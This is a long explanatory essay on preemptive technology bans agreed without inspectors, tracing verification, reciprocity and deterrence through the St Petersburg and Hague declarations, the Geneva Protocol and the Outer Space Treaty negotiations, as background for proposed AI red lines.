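# Why technology bans without inspectors have mostly been observed, and whether AI bans could work the same way

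## Bans agreed before a technology is in use, and without inspectors

A preemptive ban is a prohibition that governments or professions agree on before a technology exists or is widely used, when nobody can be sure how useful or dangerous it will be. Most laws against a technology come after it has done harm. Governments have adopted preemptive bans since the nineteenth century, chiefly for weapons. Those now in force cover nuclear weapons in orbit, hostile manipulation of the weather, lasers designed to blind and, in some countries, human cloning.

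Most of these agreements gave nobody the right to inspect. Even so, few breaches have been publicly confirmed, and people who study the bans disagree about why. Some researchers and campaigners now propose AI red lines, which are absolute prohibitions on specified AI behaviours, uses or kinds of development. Whether these would need inspectors depends partly on why the older bans have mostly been observed.

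### Compliance, and the ways of checking it

Compliance means behaving as a rule requires, whatever the reason. A state that never wanted a weather weapon complies with the ban on weather weapons as fully as a state that scrapped one. Breaches need not be deliberate. Michael Gleason of The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space, says the causes of breaches include ambiguous wording, loopholes, honest misunderstanding and a lack of money or technical skill.

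Verification means agreed procedures by which parties collect evidence and judge whether others are complying. Silverstein (2023), in *Verifying Compliance*, a study of possible limits on anti-satellite weapons, describes a sequence in which parties monitor one another, analyse what they find, reach a judgement and try to settle any dispute that follows. The process is meant both to catch cheats and to discourage them. Silverstein surveyed a century of agreements and found five common methods: reports by states on themselves, inspections by other parties, inspections by an international organisation, remote monitoring with national equipment, and remote monitoring with international equipment.

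Inspection, the most intrusive of these, is access to a site, object or record, granted under an agreement, to check compliance. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases on the continent and gives its parties a right of access to one another's stations at any time, which they regularly use. So a ban on militarising a place can include inspectors from the start.

National technical means are a state's own intelligence systems, such as satellites, radar and sensors, that it uses to monitor other states without their help or permission. Few states have good ones. According to Silverstein, only the United States operates a worldwide system for detecting missile launches.

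Many treaties contain a consultation or complaint clause, which is weaker than an inspection clause because it lets a state ask questions or make an accusation but not look inside anything. One example is in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (1977), which forbids states to turn natural processes such as the weather into weapons. Any party may ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a committee of experts, and he must do so within a month. The committee gathers facts and circulates a summary of every view it has heard, but it may not vote on matters of substance. Its members can request information, though no state has to open a site to them. A party that suspects a breach may also complain to the UN Security Council, enclosing whatever evidence it has. All parties promise to cooperate if the Council investigates, but any of its five permanent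 members can veto an investigation. Routine inspections can give the first sign of a breach, whereas a state using a complaint clause must already have some other reason to suspect one, and any access then depends on a political decision.

No verification system catches every violation, and governments do not demand one that does. Gleason explains that the United States has asked for "effective" verification in past treaties, meaning that it can detect, in good time, any non-compliance that might alter its relative strategic position. This standard is meant to catch militarily significant violations, which are large enough to change the balance of power before others can respond. Smaller violations may go undetected without defeating the purpose of the treaty. The standard suits weapons better than it suits human cloning, where one birth would be a complete breach.

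### Five sets of rules compared

| Rule | What it forbids | Whom it binds | What checking it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Deployment: placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, or stationing them in space in any other way | States parties, including the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom | Consultation about harmful interference; visits to installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not to satellites |
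| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Development, production, possession and transfer, and in effect use | 189 states parties | Consultation; complaint to the Security Council |
| Environmental modification convention (1977) | Hostile use above a threshold of damage; possession stays lawful | 78 states parties | Consultation; expert committee; complaint to the Security Council |
| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | Use and transfer; production and possession stay lawful | 111 states parties in March 2025 | None in the protocol itself |
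| Human cloning rules (1998 and 2005) | Creating a human being genetically identical to another (European protocol); a UN declaration calls on states to prohibit all human cloning | The protocol, at most 31 states; the declaration, nobody | No inspection clause in the protocol; enforcement falls to national law |

The table's second column explains a good deal of the fourth. Using a weapon leaves victims and often witnesses, while possession can stay hidden inside a closed building, so a ban on possession needs inspectors much more than a ban on use does. The negotiators of the protocol on blinding lasers knew this. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), a Red Cross lawyer's account of the talks, records that ten states wanted to ban production of the lasers as well. Four states objected that this would require verification measures, which the conference had no time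 to negotiate, and production was left out of the text. An Austrian proposal for a simple duty to consult was also dropped for lack of time. As a result, the protocol, which has 111 parties (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*), has less compliance machinery than any other treaty in the table. Inspectors might have added little to the protocol as agreed, since Silverstein judges on-site inspection well suited to confirming that a state has destroyed a stockpile but poorly suited to policing what soldiers do in battle.

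The space treaty, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, gives its parties something close to an inspection right, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Article XII opens all stations, equipment and vehicles there to visitors from other parties, on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable notice. Article IV's ban on nuclear weapons also covers orbits around the Earth, but no article lets anyone examine a satellite there. Silverstein notes that no state has used Article XII, in large part because there is little on the Moon to inspect and nobody there to inspect it. *Outer Space Treaty*, a short summary by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, says the treaty has no measures for compliance. That is close to true for weapons in orbit, since the only formal recourse is to request consultation about an activity that might interfere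 with others' peaceful use of space.

The biological convention was not strictly preemptive. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed the use of such weapons, and the convention requires its members to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes. That requirement would be pointless if no state had stocks. The convention belongs in the comparison as a test case because it forbids possession, which is hardest to see from outside, and provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that hold the treaty's official documents, secretly broke it for years.

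No binding worldwide treaty bans human cloning. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) is fully preemptive, since its preamble describes human cloning as something that "may become a technical possibility". But a state may join the protocol only if it has also joined the parent convention on biomedicine, which had 31 ratifications in November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had not ratified it. At the United Nations, efforts to write a binding treaty failed, as UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning* reports, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The United Nations record of that session shows that many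 of the delegates who voted against the text said they opposed cloning to produce a child. The Assembly was divided over therapeutic cloning, the making of cloned embryos for medical research, which the declaration appeared to condemn too. Several governments remarked that the declaration did not bind them.

### Three explanations and a small model

One explanation for why bans are observed without inspectors is that breaches would be noticed anyway, because satellites or radar might detect them or the victims would complain. Another is that scientists police one another. Journals refuse to publish the work, funders withdraw their money, and colleagues expose and exclude the offender. A third, which gives the bans less credit, is that perhaps few people wanted the banned technology, because it was unreliable or unsafe, or because a legal alternative worked better. All three can be true of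 the same ban, and their importance may differ between countries.

A simple piece of arithmetic helps to keep them apart. It is an illustration only, and the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a state or a laboratory would gain G from breaking a rule without being found out. If it is caught, it loses that gain and pays a penalty L, which might be sanctions, a rival's matching programme or a ruined career. Let p be the chance of detection. Cheating then brings, on average,

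(1 − p) × G − p × L.

In its simplest form, the incentive to defect is what a party expects to gain by breaking a rule minus what it expects to lose if caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of being caught, p, is greater than G/(G + L), where G is the gain from cheating undetected and L is the loss from being caught.

If the temptation is modest and the penalty heavy, with G = 10 and L = 90, the threshold is 10/100, so any chance of detection above 10 per cent is enough to deter. If the figures are reversed, with G = 90 and L = 10, the chance of detection has to exceed 90 per cent, which few real arrangements could achieve. If G is zero or negative, meaning that the banned technology is useless or worse, no detection is needed.

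The explanations affect different parts of the formula. Outside surveillance raises p. Scientists who report a colleague also raise p, and when they exclude him they raise L. Lack of demand lowers G, and if G is low enough, p and L hardly matter. So the same weak checking might suffice for one technology and fail badly for another.

In practice, deterrence depends on the would-be cheat's own estimate of p, which may be far from the real chance of detection. The model assumes that cheating is exposed early enough to cancel the gain. If a cheat is caught late and keeps what it won, deterrence requires p to be greater than G/L. With G = 10 and L = 90, the threshold rises only from 10 to about 11 per cent, but with G = 90 and L = 10 it rises to 900 per cent, so even certain detection would not deter. Silverstein insists for the same reason that verification must find cheating before the cheat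 gains a military advantage from it.

Someone also has to impose the penalty for a violation, which can take years. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Washington and Moscow had given up a class of missiles. According to Gleason, the United States raised its concerns with Russia in May 2013, judged Russia to be in violation in July 2014, declared a material breach in December 2018 and left the treaty in August 2019, five years after finding the violation.

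### What a clean record can mean

At least four situations would result in no reported breaches, so the absence of reports does not show that a ban works.

The ban may have held someone back, but showing this requires evidence that an actor wanted the technology, could have had it and gave it up because of the rule. The US Department of Defense stopped an army programme for a rifle-mounted laser in October 1995, as negotiators were finishing the protocol on blinding laser weapons, and officials linked the decision to the ban under discussion. This case is evidence that the ban had an effect, but one cancelled programme does not explain the conduct of 111 states.

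States may also observe a ban because they had no interest in the technology. By September 2023, 35 countries had pledged not to carry out destructive tests of missiles against satellites, but Silverstein observes that most of them had no such weapon and no prospect of one. Their perfect compliance is therefore almost no evidence of the pledge's strength. If states that never joined a ban also abstain, the legal obligation can hardly be the whole reason, although a wider stigma might still influence them. Verification can establish what a state did but, as Silverstein stresses, not why, so better verification would not settle the question.

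Some breaches may also have gone undetected. This matters most where a treaty bans possession and a small site would be enough to break it, as with biological weapons. An absence of reported breaches is weaker evidence of compliance when checking is weak, as it is almost by definition in treaties without inspectors.

Finally, the rule may be so narrow that little counts as a breach. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that the orbital ban leaves states free to send ballistic missiles with nuclear warheads through space, and that the treaty never defines "weapons of mass destruction". The environmental convention is narrower still. The International Committee of the Red Cross's factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026) says a breach requires a hostile purpose, harm to another party to the convention, and effects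 that are either widespread, long-lasting or severe. An understanding reached during the negotiations defines "widespread" as covering several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" as lasting months, or about a season, and "severe" as causing grave harm to people, an economy, natural resources or other property.

Some governments tried to clarify or remove this threshold during the original talks and again at the review conferences, but they never reached consensus, according to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. *A Sleeping Giant*, Jarose's legal study of the convention, calls even the definition of the forbidden techniques "somewhat opaque". The convention has 78 parties, so it does not protect most of the world's states. And because it forbids only hostile use, a government could spend decades perfecting a way to steer storms and would violate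 the convention only if it used one against another party.

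## 1868–1939: early weapons declarations that relied on honour and reciprocity

The environmental convention at least lets a state complain. The earliest preemptive bans, which governments signed between 1868 and 1907, had no complaint procedure, expert committee or inspectors. Each government promised to comply, and its enemies would find out in battle whether it had.

### Explosive bullets

In 1863 the Russian army invented a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, for use against ammunition wagons. By 1867 it had a version that also exploded on hitting something soft, such as a human body. *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a note on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu, explains that the Russian government did not want to use this bullet or let another country benefit from it, and so proposed an international ban.

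Russia at first wanted to keep using explosive bullets against wagons. Under such a rule, the legality of a shot would have depended on what the soldier was aiming at, and the delegates who met at St Petersburg in 1868 chose to ban explosive bullets altogether. They limited the ban to projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes, which kept artillery shells lawful. Both decisions made a breach easier to recognise. For example, a surgeon who found the remains of an explosive bullet would not have to guess what the marksman had intended to hit.

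The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* binds its parties only "in case of war among themselves". Britain, which had a small army and relied on better equipment, insisted on this limit and so kept its freedom to fire explosive bullets in colonial wars. The declaration also stops applying in a war once a non-party joins either side. The parties reserved the right to negotiate again when science produced new weapons. The text includes no means of checking compliance and no penalty for violations.

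There were accusations of breaches in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 and the Boer War of 1880–81, but explosive bullets never became standard infantry ammunition. Major General Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate at the Hague conference of 1899, thought the ban had lasted because no army had built its tactics around them, which would mean that demand was weak. But Prussia, Austria, Switzerland and Bavaria had all developed explosive bullets by 1868, and the inventor of the British version expected every army to adopt something similar. The ban may have stopped armies from coming to rely on the bullets, though nobody can now separate that effect from the effect of their modest value.

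### Reciprocity in place of inspectors

Reciprocity means that each side keeps a rule only if the other side does. It suits a ban on battlefield use because the victims see the violation, usually know which army committed it, and can respond in kind.

In the arithmetic of the previous section, the chance of detection is then close to 1. But the attacker still benefits from surprise, so deterrence depends on how heavy the retaliation will be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an army expects to gain 10 from a surprise attack and lose 30 when the enemy retaliates with the same weapon. The army has good reason to hold back. If the enemy has no such weapon and no prospect of getting one, the army loses only what other countries are willing to impose. If they impose nothing, even certain detection won't deter the attack.

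The clauses limiting each declaration to its own parties wrote this bargain into law, but they left most of Asia and Africa unprotected. At The Hague, the Dutch delegate, van Karnebeek, presented that gap as a reason for Britain to accept a ban on the expanding or "dum-dum" bullet, which was made at an arsenal near Calcutta and had a partly exposed lead core that spread inside the body. *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, an account by Frederick Holls of the American delegation, describes an informal meeting at which van Karnebeek assured the British that the ban would not apply to what he called savage warfare, because it would bind them only against other parties. Britain still refused. Ardagh had publicly defended the bullet as necessary for colonial fighting, but he also doubted whether the ordinary British bullet was adequate for war in Europe, where the ban would still apply.

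### Balloons: a ban that ran out

The Russian tsar, whose government wanted to halt the development of new arms, called the Hague conference of 1899. Most of that programme failed. A proposal to renounce automatic muskets, which no army had yet adopted, won nine votes, with six against and six abstentions, and Russia was the only great power in favour. Six governments, including Britain, Germany and Russia, would give up submarine torpedo boats only if everyone did. France and several smaller states wanted the boats for coastal defence, so that proposal failed too. Besides the ban on expanding bullets, the conference agreed to prohibit two methods of attack that hardly existed.

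Declaration (IV,1) of 1899 banned dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons for five years. It also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", so later inventions such as the aeroplane would fall under it. Its weakness was the time limit. Balloons were too inaccurate in 1899 to be of much military use, and the delegates expected steerable airships soon, so they agreed to give up the weapon only while it was ineffective.

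The ban expired on 4 September 1905. China ratified it in November 1904, according to Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, a Dutch government treaty record, and so was bound for less than ten months. A second Hague conference replaced the ban with the *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1907), which was meant to last until the end of a third conference. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, progress in flight had by then made the great powers more reserved, and France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia stayed out. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified it. The third conference never met, so the 1907 declaration is formally still in force.

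Britain had refused the ban of 1899, but by 1907 it supported one because it feared that aircraft would undermine its naval supremacy. France, Germany and Italy were ahead in aeronautics and had more to lose from a ban.

In November 1911 an Italian airman dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya, the first successful bombing from an aeroplane. Italy broke neither balloon declaration, since its obligation under the old one had expired and it had not joined the new one. By the end of the First World War all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities. The 1907 conference had also forbidden attacks on undefended towns and buildings "by whatever means", which delegates added to cover attack from the air, but the rule did not protect defended places. The balloon ban therefore failed mostly because the old declaration expired and some countries refused to join the new one, problems that better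 detection would not have solved.

### Gas shells: a weapon nobody had seen

Captain Scheine, the Russian naval delegate, proposed banning gas shells after the conference had rejected his wider plans. *The Two Hague Conferences*, Hull's 1908 history, records an Austro-Hungarian delegate's objection that every explosive gives off some harmful gas. Scheine replied that he meant only shells designed to spread it, and the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* therefore covers "projectiles the sole object of which" is the diffusion of such gases. Supporters compared the shells to poisoned drinking water and warned that they would kill more civilians than ordinary shells if fired into a besieged city.

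Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, cast the only vote in the subcommittee against the ban on gas shells. He argued that no such shell was in practical use or had been adequately tested, so nobody could know whether it would be decisive or would cause needless suffering. People had once condemned firearms and torpedoes as cruel and treacherous too, he said, and now used them without scruple. He also thought it illogical to spare men from gas while permitting a night attack that sank an ironclad and drowned four or five hundred of them. Andrew White, who led the American delegation, was not persuaded, and wrote in his diary that torpedoes strike only naval forces, while gas could kill women and children in towns.

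Mahan's point about ignorance was sound, but people can be harmed while governments wait for evidence. The powers did not regulate naval mines until 1907, after the Russo-Japanese War. Chinese delegates told the conference that drifting mines had by then killed five to six hundred Chinese civilians. Ignorance also makes a promise weaker, because a government that gives up an untested weapon has not yet been tempted to use it. For this reason, the American secretary of state had doubted in his instructions that such an agreement would survive the temptations of war.

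Van Karnebeek begged the Americans to make the vote unanimous, because six countries had voted yes only on that condition. Mahan refused, and Britain then also voted no. The other countries at the conference signed the declaration, and Britain accepted it in 1907, which left the United States as the only participant that had not joined.

The declaration's wording began to matter in October 1914, when German guns near Neuve-Chapelle fired shells that combined shrapnel with an irritant powder, so spreading the irritant was not their only object. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the opposing trenches. Germany argued that the declaration did not apply because a cylinder is not a projectile. It also pointed to earlier French use of tear gas.

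The German argument has some force if we consider only the declaration's text, but it is much weaker once we include the older law. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* treats the declaration as applying the customary bans on poison and on causing unnecessary suffering, which the Hague regulations on land warfare also contained, to one type of weapon.

William Crozier, an American army captain, had predicted this kind of evasion for bullets at the 1899 conference. He warned that there is "always danger in attempting to cover a principle by the specification of details". If the rule named only bullets that expand or flatten, a designer could make one that turned end over end inside the body. Crozier wanted to forbid any bullet that did more than put a man out of action. Opponents answered that such a general rule would be easier to break, because armies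 would disagree about what it meant. Both objections have weight. A broad rule stops designers from working just outside its wording, but it also makes violations harder to recognise and easier for an accused government to deny.

Britain retaliated in kind, releasing chlorine at Loos in September 1915, and both sides were soon firing many gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade. Everyone could see Germany's first attack, but the prospect of retaliation had not prevented it. Germany had the world's strongest chemical industry and could expect a lead of some months. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, concludes that the declaration had not held up.

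### The Geneva Protocol and its tests

After the war, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gap that Germany had used. It prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases and of "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", however they are delivered, and extends the ban to bacteriological weapons. Gas was by then a familiar weapon, so the ban on it was not preemptive. The protocol left states free to make and store gas, and it created no inspectors.

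Many governments attached conditions when they joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol. France and Britain declared that it bound them only towards other parties, and that it would stop binding them towards any enemy that violated it or whose allies did. In practice, they promised not to use gas first. They could lawfully keep stockpiles, which also let them threaten retaliation if an enemy used gas, so armies kept preparing for gas warfare while their governments condemned it.

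Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on soldiers and civilians in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties to the protocol. Foreign Red Cross staff treated the casualties, so Italy could hardly keep the attacks secret. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with. Italian officials defended the attacks as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities, including the alleged use of dum-dum bullets. The League of Nations had imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but they did not cover oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

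Japan used gas repeatedly in China between 1937 and 1945. It had signed the protocol but, unlike Italy, had not ratified it. China, like Ethiopia, had almost no means of retaliating. In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate in kind if Japan continued. Japan almost never used gas against American troops, who could have retaliated on a large scale.

The main belligerents in Europe in 1939–45 held large stocks of gas but hardly used them in battle. Churchill announced in May 1942 that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it on a large scale against military targets in Germany. German chemists had developed nerve agents, which the Allies did not have. Some of the chemists appear to have believed that the Allies had them too, and this mistake could still have deterred Germany from using its own. But the German state murdered enormous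 numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps, where the victims could not retaliate.

The contrast of Ethiopia and China with the European battlefields fits reciprocity much better than respect for the law. Armies probably also had reasons other than fear of retaliation to avoid gas. It contaminates ground that an advancing army wants to cross, it hampered the horses the German army still relied on, and few generals regarded it as decisive after 1918. These reasons would have mattered less in Ethiopia, where Italy faced troops without masks.

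### What the failed bans left behind

In a 1928 study of aerial bombardment, Morton Royse argued that the more effective a weapon is, the less the rules of war generally restrict it. The votes of 1899 support his view. Governments refused to give up the automatic musket, which they expected to be useful, but accepted limits on balloons, which they did not expect to be useful. When aircraft improved, most of the great powers withdrew their promise to limit the use of balloons.

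However, a government may support a ban on a useful weapon to deny it to its rivals. Britain supported the balloon ban in 1907 because it took air power seriously. Several delegations welcomed the ban on expanding bullets because they thought it would hurt mainly Britain. Royse's rule should therefore account for who expects to benefit. A state may support banning an effective weapon if its rivals are ahead, but those rivals also have to agree, and they did not agree to the balloon ban.

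Defenders of "ex ante regulation", or rules made before a weapon is used in battle, judge the early bans over a longer period. They argue that law grows by analogy, so even a failed ban gives later negotiators wording and precedents. They count as a recent success of this method the protocol on blinding lasers, for which campaigners drew a parallel with the gas casualties of 1918. They accept that prediction is difficult and that campaigners have no victims to point to before a weapon is used.

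The best example is the ban on expanding bullets. The delegates who adopted it in 1899 cited the St Petersburg Declaration, and British ministers struggled to explain how expanding bullets, which did not explode, respected the spirit of the older rule. Britain accepted the ban in 1907, partly to protect its reputation, although some of its soldiers still wanted the bullet.

The record on gas also gives them some support. The Trench recounts that experts at the League's disarmament talks of 1932–34 fully formulated what became the General Purpose Criterion. It prohibits toxic substances according to the purpose for which someone holds or uses them, so a new chemical or container does not escape the ban. This addresses the problem that Crozier raised and that the German cylinders exposed. The 1972 biological and 1993 chemical weapons conventions both rest on the criterion. It is hard to tell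 how much of this came from the 1899 declaration, because the war had by then given governments a far stronger reason to act than they had at The Hague.

An early declaration can take decades to lead to a binding treaty, as it did with bombing. Lawyers drafted rules of air warfare in 1923 that forbade bombing to terrorise civilians, but no government adopted them. The League cited them when it condemned air raids in Spain and China in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in a 1963 case about the atomic bombs. States agreed on formal rules for air attacks on land targets only in 1977, seventy-eight years after the balloon declaration, and the earlier texts did not protect the cities bombed in between. If any later treaty counts as evidence that an earlier one succeeded, almost no ban can be called a failure, and the claim that early bans influenced later ones becomes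 very hard to test. That claim is most convincing where later negotiators copied or cited the older text, as they did with bullets.

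## 1960–1967: the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and reliance on national intelligence

The early declarations mostly covered weapons that an enemy would recognise as soon as an army used them. A bomb could stay in orbit unused for months, and from the ground it might look like a weather satellite. In 1960 the United States would consider banning such bombs only if somebody could check compliance. By 1967 it had joined a treaty that gave nobody the right to inspect satellites, and it relied on its own intelligence services instead.

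### The demand for inspection, 1960–62

President Eisenhower proposed the ban to the UN General Assembly in September 1960. Nations would agree, "subject to verification", to put no weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and the United Nations would verify every spacecraft launch (Dembling and Arons, 1967, *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*).

The Kennedy administration kept the condition. In April 1962 it offered a plan for general disarmament whose first stage included the ban, advance notice of all launches and inspection of the vehicles. Few officials expected general disarmament soon, so the offer carried little risk. Then Canada's foreign minister, without consulting Washington, suggested a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space. The suggestion surprised the US negotiators, according to *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025), a history of American space diplomacy.

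The United States was secretly building spy satellites, and even the existence of the agency that ran them, the National Reconnaissance Office, was classified. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (26 May 1962), Kennedy asked the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, NASA and the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) for a negotiating position that would protect the satellites.

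The resulting NSAM 156 committee, the Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy, reported in July. Its *Report on Political and Informational Aspects of Satellite Reconnaissance Policy* advised the government to reject any general right to inspect satellites before launch and to refuse to declare what they carried. Most members also opposed a proposal for advance notice of launches, because it would help the Soviet Union hide things from the satellites and perhaps attack them. The ACDA member dissented, arguing that leaving space launches out of a wider set of notifications would look suspicious. The committee allowed exceptions for specific disarmament agreements, so Washington could keep demanding inspection as part of a disarmament plan that nobody expected to carry out.

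Defence officials also objected that, although inspectors might find a warhead before launch, the United States could not detect one already in orbit. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) describes the committee as unanimously opposed to a ban. The committee's July report is less clear-cut, because the members could not agree on whether to propose a separate ban with inspection. According to Buono, they recommended firmly opposing the Canadian idea because it did not provide for inspection.

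### Starfish Prime and Kennedy's question

On the night of 8 July 1962, Hawaiian time, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific to learn how such explosions would affect missiles, satellites and communications. The test, called Starfish Prime, blew fuses on Oahu. Electrons from the blast became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and damaged satellites' solar cells. Buono lists at least six damaged satellites, including a Soviet one and Britain's first. Porteous counts eight damaged or destroyed out of the 24 then in orbit.

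Starfish led to the space treaty less directly than Porteous suggests. Kennedy had ordered the committee's review six weeks before the explosion, and its members were thinking about spy satellites and bombs aimed at the ground. Starfish had a more direct effect on the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which outlawed nuclear explosions in space. The explosion also embarrassed a government that was promising to keep space peaceful, which gave Kennedy another reason to want an agreement.

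Kennedy was ready to accept the committee's advice, but first he asked whether it had considered a ban that each side would police with its own intelligence. Raymond Garthoff, the committee's secretary, told him it had not fully examined the idea, and Kennedy ordered more work on it. In a July memorandum to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every field of disarmament. He wrote that a declaration without inspectors might still be in the country's interest if it could get nothing better.

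The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, disagreed. They thought weapons in orbit might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines. They argued that a ban without inspectors would set a bad precedent and let the Soviet Union develop an orbital weapon in secret while the United States developed none. The CIA feared that Soviet negotiators would try to add a ban on spy satellites.

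Kennedy overruled them, and a memorandum signed by his adviser Kaysen (1962) records his approval on 2 October. On 5 September Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, had already said publicly that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit and that doing so was not a rational strategy for the foreseeable future. He warned that the United States would follow if the Soviet Union went first, so the restraint depended on reciprocity, as in the older bargains, but without a treaty.

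### A resolution that bound nobody

The Soviet government at first refused. On 17 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and its ambassador in Washington told an American official that any ban would have to come with the removal of US bases from Europe and Asia. The crisis then made both governments more interested in arms control, and in the summer of 1963 they agreed on the test ban after ten days of talks in Moscow.

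Failure to agree on inspections kept underground tests out of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. In April 1963, according to an official history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the United States and Britain proposed seven automatic seismic stations and seven on-site inspections a year to check for underground tests. The Soviet Union had offered three stations and would not accept more. The treaty therefore banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side trusted its own instruments. American Vela satellites could detect the radiation from an explosion in space from far away. A bomb in orbit gives no such signal before it explodes, yet Washington was willing to ban orbital bombs without inspectors.

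The Soviet government was also nervous about inspection. In September 1963 the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev told Garthoff privately that it had been "very wary" of what the Americans might demand. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on inspection. Gromyko soon told the General Assembly that the Soviet Union was ready to ban nuclear weapons from space. Porteous credits Garthoff's initiative with much of this progress, although Kennedy's decision a year earlier had made Garthoff's answer possible.

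Senior American officials settled the details on 8 October. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* shows that the Joint Chiefs, who had complained the year before about a ban without inspection, now opposed accepting inspection. They also wanted to keep the option of putting small nuclear weapons in orbit, and hoped that the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" might not cover them. Rusk answered that everyone would take the phrase to include all nuclear weapons, and that if the United States could not say so, it should stay out of the arrangement.

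Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, pointed out that the plan depended on few objects being in orbit. If 100 to 500 appeared, he said, "there would be a reason to worry". An exception for armed defensive satellites would make large numbers lawful and so remove the only check.

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation on 17 October 1963, calling on states not to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The State Department's *Editorial Note* explains that Kennedy preferred a resolution to a formal agreement because it would avoid problems with Congress. The resolution was not legally binding, so his administration did not have to show it could detect every violation. According to the State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*, officials also planned a public statement that would let the United States reopen the question of verification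 later, or withdraw.

Besides Soviet restraint, the United States gained what seemed, by the autumn of 1963, to be tacit Soviet acceptance of reconnaissance from space. Soviet delegates had spent years attacking it as a violation of sovereignty, but by then the Soviet Union had spy satellites of its own. Both governments could therefore keep their satellites closed to inspectors and use them to watch each other.

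### From Resolution 1884 to Article IV

In June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft binding treaty. Article IV of the final text forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around Earth, install them on celestial bodies, or station them in space "in any other manner". It does not forbid developing an orbital weapon or keeping one on the ground.

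Negotiators disagreed about inspection only for the Moon and other celestial bodies. The United States wanted access to installations there at all times. The Soviet Union wanted visits to depend on reciprocity and argued that unannounced visitors could endanger a base. The American delegation feared that the Soviet Union could keep visitors out of its own bases by never asking to visit anyone else's. According to Buono, the delegation still accepted reciprocity and reasonable notice after the Soviet Union dropped a demand for equal access to satellite-tracking stations in other countries.

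Article XII covers only stations on celestial bodies, and neither superpower wanted to extend it to satellites. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit*, the American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. Article X lets a state ask to observe another's launches, but the other state must agree.

After the treaty was signed in January 1967, American officials argued that it did not forbid a state from inspecting another state's satellites. According to one memorandum, approaching a satellite to look at it would not be harmful interference, and in any case the treaty protected peaceful activities, and a bomb in orbit was not peaceful. The State Department's legal adviser added that a state with strong evidence of a hidden weapon could invoke other rights, such as self-defence. The treaty does not address the question, so these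 were American interpretations, and a government that intercepted an innocent satellite would have had trouble defending them.

### What American intelligence could see

In September 1966, during the treaty talks, the Joint Chiefs warned that the United States "does not now have the capability to verify the presence" of nuclear weapons in orbit. They accepted the treaty but wanted more work on detection. The Space Review suggests that they may also have seen a chance to promote the Air Force's planned Manned Orbiting Laboratory.

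The administration answered in a memorandum of December 1966 that a single weapon in space would not upset the strategic balance. A useful force would need many weapons and a large supporting organisation, which would be extremely difficult to conceal. The administration was applying the test of the militarily significant breach, which asks whether the United States would learn of such a programme early enough to act before its rival gained an advantage.

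The Joint Chiefs were right that the United States could not identify a bomb in orbit, but the administration claimed only that it could detect a programme to put many there. In February 1967 officials preparing for the Senate's questions wrote that the United States could very easily detect any satellite in a low orbit and would almost certainly notice a launch. They conceded that it was difficult to tell an armed satellite from a harmless one, and that a well-disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. Another memorandum that month said that the Soviet Union could orbit a few nuclear weapons without detection, but not a large number.

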